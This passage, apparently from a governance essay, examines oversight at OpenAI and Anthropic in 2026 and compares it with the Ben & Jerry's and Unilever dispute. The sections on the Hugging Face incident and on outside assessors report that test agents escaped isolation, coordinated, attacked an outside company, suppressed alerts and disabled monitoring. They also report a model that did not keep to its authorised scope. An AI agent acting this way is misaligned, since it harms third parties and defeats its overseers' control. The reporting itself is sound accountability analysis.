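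#### Staff

The critics found no public sign that anyone works full-time to help the nonprofit oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and those it announced were for grants and general operations. It still had no chief executive in September. The committee's members are part-time directors, so without staff they would depend on the people they supervise to sort and explain the evidence.

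PBC employees may be helping the committee under the services agreement, which OpenAI has not published. But when Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified, he called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety", and did not describe the nonprofit as an overseer. The question was whether the nonprofit had staff doing safety research, however, and a committee can check research without doing any. If the committee does lack staff, the structure is not at fault, because the Foundation's board has the right to demand them.

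#### The same people on both boards

In September 2026 the review counted ten Foundation directors, all but Kolter also serving on the PBC's board. Six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo's company, Quora, is a major customer. David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, joined both boards in July as OpenAI prepared for a possible stock market listing (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both banks are OpenAI customers.

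*OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company, also cites a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras. OpenAI signed it about two months after the settlement, when Altman, Greg Brockman and D'Angelo held personal stakes in Cerebras.

These ties create different incentives. A bank's chief executive may want better models soon, but has more reason than most customers to want them secure. A director's stake in a supplier is more troubling, because the director profits when OpenAI grows. The settlement requires most PBC directors to be independent, but lets the PBC's board decide whether an outside interest compromises a director's judgement.

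The overlap matters less for safety decisions than for others, because the mission-only rule gives a director the same duty on both boards. It may even help, since directors who also sit on the PBC's board should hear more about the business than a separate board would, and OpenAI's independent directors in 2023 complained of hearing too little. The overlap is more of a problem earlier, when someone has to decide whether a proposal raises a safety issue at all. If nine people treat a proposal as a commercial matter on the PBC's board, they are unlikely to see it differently as the Foundation's directors.

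#### What counts as safety and security

OpenAI has not said publicly what "safety and security" covers. Not For Private Gain asks, for example, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. A director could treat that contract as a security issue because of what the models might do, or as an ordinary sale to a large customer. The California agreement required OpenAI to send Bonta's office the contract setting out the committee's approval right, so the state should know more than the public.

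Jesse Fried has the opposite worry, that the overseers have too much freedom. He argues that they are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023" (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). He thinks OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to change the terms if the structure spoils a stock market listing. The California agreement ends only if both sides consent. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contract would survive a listing.

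### The second director and the first report

The settlement gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. California's text calls for a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in 2025, but even *OpenAI Report Card* counts the requirement as met. It dismisses the appointment as the bare minimum because nine of the 11 directors still sit on both boards.

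Christiano's appointment matters more than his single vote suggests. He was one of Anthropic's first trustees and helped develop a standard method of training language models. He joined the SSC as well as the board, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026). On joining, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A director willing to publish that about the company is unlikely to be a "non-boat-rocker". He could be outvoted nine to two on the full board, but on a committee that reviews releases, one member who can read a test report closely may change what the others ask.

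The agreement also requires OpenAI to publish a report, at least once a year, showing progress towards its mission. It gives no date for the first one, but Not For Private Gain expected it around the anniversary in late October 2026. None had appeared by September, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has published one since. The critics asked for the report to cover the committee's staff, how the committee had used its powers and what it had heard about safety incidents. The agreement doesn't require that much detail, so a report on grants and medical research might satisfy the wording while containing very little about oversight.

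### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents isolated from the internet and from each other, but about 700 of them took part in the attack. The incident is a good test of oversight because OpenAI's staff saw warning signs for about two months beforehand. The dates come mainly from Not For Private Gain, which drew on reports by OpenAI, outside investigators and the press.

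| Date in 2026 | What people saw and did |
|---|---|
| May | An OpenAI team noticed that supposedly separate agents were exchanging messages, but did not grasp the significance |
| 27 June | Staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server, and staff repaired it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |
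| 11–13 July | The agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which it had also reported to the police |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, having taken about a week to realise it |

Several people could have stopped the work. The staff who investigated on 27 June could have recommended stopping, and whoever restarted the evaluations on 7 July could have waited. The SSC probably had the authority to stop it too. The agreements let it oversee model development and require measures to reduce a risk, which would presumably include better isolation for a test, although the strongest power they name is halting a release.

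It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee before the attack. If its members never heard about the escaped agents, OpenAI had no working procedure for bringing such news to them. If they heard and let the tests continue, their judgement was poor, or the evidence looked less alarming at the time than it does now. If they objected and managers went ahead anyway, the powers in the agreements are much weaker than they seem.

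The silence fits the first explanation best but doesn't prove it. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation, which is an appropriate role but an awkward one if its members had missed a warning themselves. According to Сизов, Kolter had made no public comment on the recent incidents by early September.

If OpenAI had required staff to tell the committee within a day whenever an agent got out of its test environment, the committee might have heard two weeks before the attack, based on the evidence staff had by 27 June. But the staff closest to the problem thought it safe to continue, and part-time directors might well have agreed. The rule would also produce many reports. California alleges that OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests. Directors who received all of these reports would need someone to pick out the dangerous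 incidents, so the committee's lack of visible staff also matters here.

Not For Private Gain treats the incident as a sign that OpenAI may have broken the mission-only rule. That goes further than the evidence, because engineers and their managers, not directors, made the known decisions, and people can misjudge a risk without thinking about profit. The incident is better evidence that a rule about what directors may consider has little effect on decisions that never reach them.

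### California's lawsuit

Under the settlement, senior people from the PBC must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. Bonta evidently wanted more than those meetings gave him. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he announced an investigation in September 2026, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued both the Foundation and the PBC on 16 November. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80 or more incidents.

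Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warnings and misled the public about its safeguards. He blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July. No court has yet tested either account.

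According to Xinhua, Bonta's suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Press accounts of the suit mention no claim that OpenAI broke the restructuring agreement. Bonta wrote that AI developers must act safely "like any business", and he could have used the same laws against a company with no nonprofit. So far, the lawsuit supports relying on general law to protect the public more than it supports relying on a charity's special duties.

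The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, but a court might count the violations quite differently. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and wants a judge to order changes to its practices. These remedies could matter much more. If the Foundation had to pay, the money would come from a charity meant to benefit the public.

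### Outside assessors

On the day Bonta sued, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as organisations that would examine its models from inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can see some of the unreleased models, source code and monitoring systems that OpenAI's own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo, for example, will check whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

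This could give the SSC evidence that doesn't pass through OpenAI's managers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but points out limits to the arrangement. Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access, but the assessors will get only selected access. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

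The assessors, like any committee, may also not know to ask about an incident that triggered no alert, and no access agreement solves that problem. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

### Similar incidents at other companies

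On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models, like OpenAI's, had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Press reports of a similar incident at Meta followed on 5 August. The three companies choose their directors in very different ways.

| Company | Who elects the directors | How the models got out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Foundation | They escaped from an isolated environment |
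| Anthropic | The Trust and the other stockholders | An outside vendor's mistake left them without isolation |
| Meta | Stockholders, in practice Mark Zuckerberg | An outside vendor's mistake left them without isolation |

Not For Private Gain, the source of this account of the causes, considers OpenAI's incident arguably the worst. It is critical of OpenAI but gives concrete reasons. Only OpenAI's agents worked together on a large scale, and only OpenAI's incident affected a model's training as well as its testing. It also notes that only OpenAI's staff discovered the problem early. Whoever noticed deserves credit, but the early discovery makes the failure of oversight worse because there was time to act. Anthropic's breaches went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), so the company took months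 to disclose them.

The critics' comparison does not include Google, whose parent Alphabet is an ordinary corporation, but this doesn't mean that Google's tests were safer. Pusateri's phrase "every major AI lab" would include Google, though he was describing a shared problem and named no incident there.

The comparison shows that neither a controlling nonprofit nor a trust is enough to prevent this kind of accident. It also weakens any claim that investor pressure alone explains such accidents, since two of the companies had deliberately limited investors' power. Any company that hires a contractor to run its tests could make the kind of mistakes Anthropic and Meta made.

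The public record of incidents cannot show that the structures work equally well. Companies differ in how many tests they run, how dangerous their models are, how many escapes they notice and how many they admit to. Suppose Larkfield runs 1,000 tests, loses control of its agents in ten, and notices and publishes all ten. A rival runs the same number and loses control in 40, but notices and publishes only five. Larkfield would look twice as dangerous from public incidents, even though it lost control a quarter as often. OpenAI's own count rose from 27 to more than 80 when investigators started asking.

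It would be fairer to compare companies by how quickly problems reach their boards. A governance structure can do little about an engineer's mistake, but it might affect how soon a director learns of it and whether anyone then stops the work. This comparison would require each company to publish when staff first noticed a problem and when they told the board. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to explain in its annual report how it kept the SSC informed as incidents came to light, and what the committee did in response.

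## Do written safety commitments bind the people who wrote them?

Engineers and managers, not directors, made the known decisions that led up to the Hugging Face attack. The main written guide for people in their position is a safety framework, a company's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. The company agrees to this procedure in advance but can also rewrite it, so the framework protects the public only if the company keeps it in place when following it becomes expensive.

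### Who decides at Anthropic

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and its reasons for continuing to develop them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed with training or release. They then send the report, their decision and colleagues' criticisms to the board and the Trust.

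The directors and trustees therefore normally hear about a decision after the executives have made it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes an exception. The board and the Trust must both approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because rivals' models are already dangerous.

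Suppose Larkfield adopted this policy and its chief executive wanted to release the model that sometimes gives advice on pathogens. If she argued that a new filter blocked most of the advice, she could release it and tell the board later. If she argued that a rival's model gave the same advice, she would need the approval of the directors and the trustees. She helps write the argument, so she has some influence over who must approve the release.

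The Trust has other sources of information. Anthropic must brief the trustees regularly, and since April 2026 they have been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and staff can report breaches anonymously. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

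The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, which cannot veto them.

### The pledge to pause

The best-known promise in Anthropic's 2023 policy was to stop if safety work fell behind. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a LessWrong post, quotes the company as writing that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. The 2024 version kept the commitment not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also stated that if the company could not put a required safeguard in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The company therefore no longer always had to stop completely when a safeguard was missing.

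One of the policy's thresholds concerned AI research. If a model could do enough of it by itself, Anthropic had to show that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and needed more subjective assessments than the company would like (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the pledge to pause.

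Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing the promise was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before keeping it had done the company harm on that scale.

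Two narrower commitments to delay replaced the pledge. One applies when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model, and lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead. The other applies when every relevant competitor has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. Both cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to copy any rival's safeguard that is much better and no more costly, but it need not delay anything while doing so.

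#### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, pushed for the change and took "significant responsibility" for it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he pointed out that the company could always revise the policy and that it had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was making commitments it could not later abandon, and that this was the company's fault.

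A critic who replied to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding and that he should hold the company to it. Another critic, thezvi, wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned commitments, including a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

Karnofsky and his critics can both be right about the facts. The text of Anthropic's commitment allowed revision, but some employees presented it as binding, and people relied on what they said. A promise of this kind restrains a company mainly because withdrawing it is embarrassing, and that did not stop Anthropic from withdrawing its promise in February 2026.

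What the mission overseers did is less clear. If the present amendment rule already applied, the board must have approved version 3.0 and the Trust must have given its view. The policy's changelog records neither the directors' votes nor the trustees' advice. Semafor attributes to a board member a remark about not tying the company to the mast, but the words are so close to Karnofsky's that Semafor may have meant him. At the time of the amendment, the Trust had not yet chosen a majority of the directors, which it did that April. The amendment therefore shows that the Trust did not prevent the change, but not whether the trustees objected to it.

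### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives a similar role to a Safety Advisory Group, made up of its own staff. The group judges which threats matter, whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. Under the April 2025 version, the group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. That version also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first acknowledge the change publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

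OpenAI had not written any safeguards for models at the framework's highest capability level, "critical", because it intended to update the framework before a model reached that level. GPT-6 Astra then reached the critical level in cybersecurity, and Not for Private Gain found in September 2026 that the update had still not appeared. OpenAI protected Astra with measures such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption. These may have been good measures, but the company chose them under pressure rather than following a standard it had set beforehand.

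The framework was out of date in other ways. OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year, but 17 months after its last revision, the framework did not mention that the company now consisted of a nonprofit and a PBC, or that the SSC could halt a release. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would revise the document because of Astra and the Hugging Face incident. The SSC's power does not depend on that revision, because OpenAI agreed to the power with two attorneys general and its managers cannot remove it by editing the framework.

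In May 2026 OpenAI had also published a Frontier Governance Framework, written to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, and a European code of practice. Not for Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the older document.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the critical level | OpenAI stops developing it further | No such commitment |
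| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Who judges thresholds and safeguards | The Safety Advisory Group | No such assignment |
| Models that only OpenAI's staff use | Covered | Mostly not covered |

The difference matters because California can punish a company for breaking its own framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation, but add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. OpenAI risks this fine for breaking the weaker document. Anthropic, too, says it addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

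A law that punishes broken promises but lets companies choose what to promise gives them a reason to promise less. The fine is also small. If Larkfield saved $150 million by breaking its framework to avoid a three-month delay, a $1 million fine would be less than 1% of the savings.

### Independent scores

Stelling and colleagues compared the frameworks of 12 companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria in four areas and published all 780 scores, with supporting quotations and reasons for each.

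Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The median for governance, which covers who decides, who challenges the decision and who audits it, was 20%. But a company that copied the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 75% in governance, the highest such figure for any of the four areas. Companies could therefore improve their governance a good deal by adopting practices that others already use.

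Most of the measures missing from the frameworks are ordinary ones. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, but the median company scored zero. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The frameworks often left unclear who had the final decision or a veto, and most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about serious steps like pausing development.

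These scores measure only what companies have written down, so a company could score well while ignoring its framework, or score badly while behaving carefully. The assessment also predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's second framework, so it doesn't show whether either would have changed the scores.

### The restraint of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both held models back in 2026, the same year that Anthropic dropped its pledge and OpenAI's framework fell behind its models. OpenAI paused some training and testing in August, as Astra approached the critical level. In September it stopped the rollout of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

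On 30 November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the industry had to "slow down enough to navigate it safely", and the company announced several measures of its own. It had already paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models. It had also limited employees' use of one new model while testing it further.

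The most expensive measure was probably a delay to the next model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as a six-week delay to a release, but WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of building a model, from November to January.

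| What the company did | Who decided, according to the reports | Rule that the reports name | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training and testing (August) | The company; no person or body named | The Preparedness Framework's critical level | Two weeks for one kind of training, according to Axios; the largest run restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | The company, after researchers raised concerns | None | No end date given |
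| Anthropic paused general releases | The company; Amodei announced it | None | Until its classifiers improve |
| Anthropic limited a model's internal use | The company; Amodei announced it | None | During further testing |
| Anthropic postponed pretraining (November) | The company; Amodei announced it | None | At least six weeks |

The press accounts of Anthropic's measures do not mention a vote by the board or the Trust. The directors and trustees may have discussed the delay in private, or asked for it. But under Anthropic's policy, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer could have made all three decisions without them.

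#### What the delay cost

Amodei called six weeks "substantial", because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 people from its model-building teams to safety and security work, in addition to the dozens it had already moved.

The company's shares rose 15.9% that day, adding roughly $200 billion to its value. This suggests that a stock market listing is compatible with caution, though other news may explain part of the rise. Over the weekend, rumours had spread that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed them, and some experts thought them overblown. Investors may also have minded the delay less because customers were not yet expecting the model. A harder test would be for a company to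 give up $150 million of sales it had already promised investors.

### Rules or judgement

One reading of 2026 is that leaders' judgement led companies to show restraint where no rule required it. Anthropic's training delay fits this reading well. The company's policy requires a delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead or if its rivals all have strong safeguards. Amodei's remark about how close the companies are makes a clear lead unlikely, and he probably would not have asked for new laws if he thought every rival was already careful enough. He also said that no particular incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had stated in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, and it did so in November.

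The other reading is that public rules and oversight made restraint more likely. If so, companies should have stopped near limits they had set in advance. OpenAI's August pause is the best example, since its framework had named the critical level more than a year earlier. However, the pause also came within weeks of the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI cited both the critical level and the incident as reasons for the changes it announced on 18 August. The pause was also brief. By September the company had restarted its largest training run and was planning to release Astra, although it had still not written the safeguards its framework had promised for such a model.

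Public goals seem to help when the work is less painful. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways round its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to look for such flaws. It had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic graded its own work, and it might have done the same without a public deadline. Still, outsiders would have seen a missed goal, which gave managers a reason to assign people to the work.

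Outside pressure is a third possible explanation for the November delay. A few weeks earlier, the research group METR had reported, after looking at Anthropic's internal data, that the models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year before. More than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and several prominent safety researchers had broken with it. Amodei did not say that any of this had influenced him. Hindustan Times reported that on the day of the listing he had promised not to bend to "business or political pressure".

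The evidence favours judgement as the immediate cause at Anthropic, and a rule combined with a recent scare at OpenAI in August. Too little is public about GPT-6.1 Astra to identify the cause, although it mattered there that researchers spoke up and somebody listened.

Safety commitments are fragile when they depend on a company's own judgement. Anthropic will extend its delay if it is "not satisfied" with its progress by January, but the people who must be satisfied also want to train the model. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not. Amodei wants legislation. He has proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic, acting alone, will try a wait of 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest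 period he would like to see in law. The difference gives a rough idea of how much further he would go if his rivals had to do the same.

### The cost of vague terms and of rigid ones

Anthropic's original policy was rigid in ways that did little for safety. It required a full set of tests every three months, which the company later said had pushed its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. In 2024 the company admitted that it had breached this rule by finishing one set three days late, partly because staff were improving the tests, which was a sensible reason for delay. It then changed the interval to six months.

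Rigid rules can also distort the evidence, because people have more reason to decide that a threshold hasn't been crossed when crossing it would cost the company more. Suppose Larkfield's framework required a three-month pause if testers got usable pathogen advice in at least 3% of attempts, and they got it in six of 200. A manager who persuades them that one of the six answers was too garbled to count lowers the rate to 2.5%, which avoids the pause and saves the company $150 million.

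Vague terms leave the same people free to reach the same result without changing the numbers. Anthropic's definition of a highly capable model depends partly on whether AI is doubling the rate of AI progress. The company has reworded this definition twice since February and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The doubling in one year that METR found, which its researchers attributed largely to help from AI, illustrates the difficulty. It sounds very much like the threshold, but METR measured well-specified tasks at one company, while the policy refers to progress in overall capabilities and compares it with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. A careful person could conclude that Anthropic had crossed the threshold or that it had not, and the policy leaves that decision to Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

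A company can write strict rules about procedure more easily than about science, because it can say who must hear about a bad result without predicting what its models will do. Larkfield could leave "usable advice" undefined and still require that the testers' report reach every director and trustee within two days, and that the trustees decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. The trustees would also need a veto over amendments, because otherwise the chief executive and the board could remove the rule when it was about to apply.

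## How mission-controlled companies outside AI have fared

When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it promised not to remove the directors who protected the company's social mission unless a majority of them requested it in writing. In December 2025 a new owner changed the company's bylaws, and by 1 January all of those directors had gone.

Ben & Jerry's is the closest precedent for OpenAI and Anthropic, because the people overseeing its mission could make an investor-owned company lose money for a cause. The trust that controls Hershey and the foundation that controls Novo Nordisk have an easier job, since they are funded partly by the companies' profits.

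### What Unilever agreed to

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and kept control after it listed its shares. By 1999 the share price had fallen by nearly half from its peak. The business was still profitable, with operating income of $13.5 million on sales of $237 million before a one-time charge, according to Just Food. Unilever bought the company for $43.60 a share, or $326 million in all, according to *Unilever's Ben & Jerry's Buyout Keeps Activism Intact* (Clark, 2000).

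To get the deal, Unilever accepted an 11-seat board. Nine seats belonged to independent directors, who elected one another and their own chair, and Unilever filled the other two. Fried and Reiter describe how the agreements divided the work.

| Subject | The board | Unilever and the chief executive it appointed |
|---|---|---|
| Social mission | "Primary responsibility" for preserving and enhancing it | The chief executive worked with the board to build it into the business |
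| Brand | "Primary responsibility" for its integrity, and power to block a licence that damaged it | Everyday use |
| Finance and operations | No power | "Primary responsibility", along with anything not given to the board |
| Choice of chief executive | One or two directors gave advice | Unilever decided |
| Charitable giving | Chose how to divide the money | The company paid |

A licence to make ice cream abroad is both a commercial contract and a use of the brand, so two "primary" responsibilities could cover the same decision. The independent directors' side was still arguing about the meaning of "primary" 26 years after the deal, in Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

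Ben & Jerry's and Unilever kept their disputes private for two decades, though Ben & Jerry's directors sometimes thought about suing Unilever. The two companies may have avoided open conflict partly because the mission usually helped sales. Jostein Solheim, then chief executive of Ben & Jerry's, said in 2016 that abandoning the mission would undermine the value of what Unilever had bought, according to Corporate Board Member's *Unilever’s Ben & Jerry’s Fiasco*.

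### The Israeli licence

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel under licence since the late 1980s. He also sold it in Israeli-controlled territories beyond the 1967 borders. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements there. That October the company narrowed the licence to "the State of Israel", but Zinger kept selling as before. Fried and Reiter say that Israeli law forbids sellers from refusing customers because of where they live. If so, the company could not stop selling in the settlements without leaving Israel.

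On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whose staff ran the website, had added to the announcement a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board told NBC that the promise did not reflect its position, but Unilever welcomed it.

Unilever's shares fell by as much as 6% that month, reducing its market value by almost $10 billion, about 30 times what it had paid for Ben & Jerry's. Unilever also published disappointing results at about the same time, so the licence cannot explain the whole fall. Other consequences are easier to trace. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of its stock. Zinger sued, and so did some of Unilever's investors. Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, announced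 his retirement in September 2022, though his failure that year to buy a large business from the drug company GSK may also have contributed.

In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him the Israeli business outright, with the right to use the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the Ben & Jerry's name indefinitely. The Ben & Jerry's board voted five to two to sue, with Unilever's two appointees against, according to Fortune (2022). Unilever said the deal had already closed. In August a judge refused to block the transfer because the board had not proved that it would harm the social mission or confuse customers.

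Fried and Reiter are mostly right that the directors achieved the opposite of their aim, since Zinger went from holding a fixed-term licence to owning the business, though he did not get the English trademarks. When the board's suit ended that December, Unilever also agreed to give $5 million to human rights groups chosen by the board's chair with Unilever's consent. It later promised to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or the farmers who grow them. The two sides were soon disputing those terms as well.

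### The agreement's fault and the directors' fault

Fried and Reiter think the directors exceeded their authority. Ben & Jerry's historical mission concerned matters such as farming, the environment and charity, and the company's articles called that mission "nonpartisan". But the articles also mentioned injustice in "international communities". If the directors misunderstood their authority, their owner, Unilever, had encouraged the mistake. Unilever said in 2021 that it had "always recognised the right" of the board to take decisions about the social mission, a statement Ben & Jerry's quoted in its *Complaint in Ben Jerrys Homemade Inc. v. Conopco Inc* (2022).

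The undefined boundary explains why the company issued two conflicting statements on one day and why each side could believe it had the right to decide on the licence, but it does not explain the size of the losses. If the agreement had clearly given the board final authority over licences, the directors could have made the same announcement, and the same states would have sold their Unilever holdings. A clearer agreement would have settled which side could decide, but it would have prevented the losses only if it had given the decision to Unilever.

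The directors' choices did more damage. They had asked for a plan in 2020, but when they announced their decision a year later, they had no lawful way to leave the settlements while staying in Israel. They also announced it 17 months before the licence ended, which gave Unilever time to undo it. Even someone who agrees with them about the settlements can think they prepared badly, much as OpenAI's directors did in 2023.

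Suppose Larkfield's trustees are primarily responsible for safety and its managers for products. If the trustees announce a three-month delay to the model's release, the managers could call the model a product and sell it to another company, which releases it the following week. Larkfield's investors would lose the $150 million in sales, less whatever the buyer paid, and the public would get the model without the extra tests.

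OpenAI has better protection against this than Ben & Jerry's had, because its Foundation must approve sales of material assets. Fried and Reiter also report that the attorneys general define safety and security issues to include all the actions and decisions of the Safety and Security Committee. The committee can therefore decide much of what counts as a safety and security issue, if it learns of the decision in time. Anthropic's trustees would be warned of a decision but could not veto it.

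### How the overseers lost their seats

The board sued again in 2024, accusing Unilever of breaking the settlement and silencing the company on Gaza. Unilever denied it. In June 2025 Unilever stopped paying the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity that received about $5 million a year from the company, saying the trustees were resisting an audit. Greenfield resigned that September, saying the independence he had secured in 2000 was gone (Chapman, 2025, *Jerry of Ben & Jerry’s quits, claiming Unilever has destroyed ‘independence’*).

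In December Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate listed company, Magnum, and kept 19.9% of it, so Unilever's stockholders would now bear much less of the cost of another dispute. Magnum immediately limited Ben & Jerry's directors to nine years of service, including years already served. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that this removed three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. The remaining independent directors left after declining to certify Magnum's new code of conduct, according to CFO Brew's *Magnum Ice Cream trims Ben & Jerry's board*. That left only the chief executive and another director whom Unilever had appointed.

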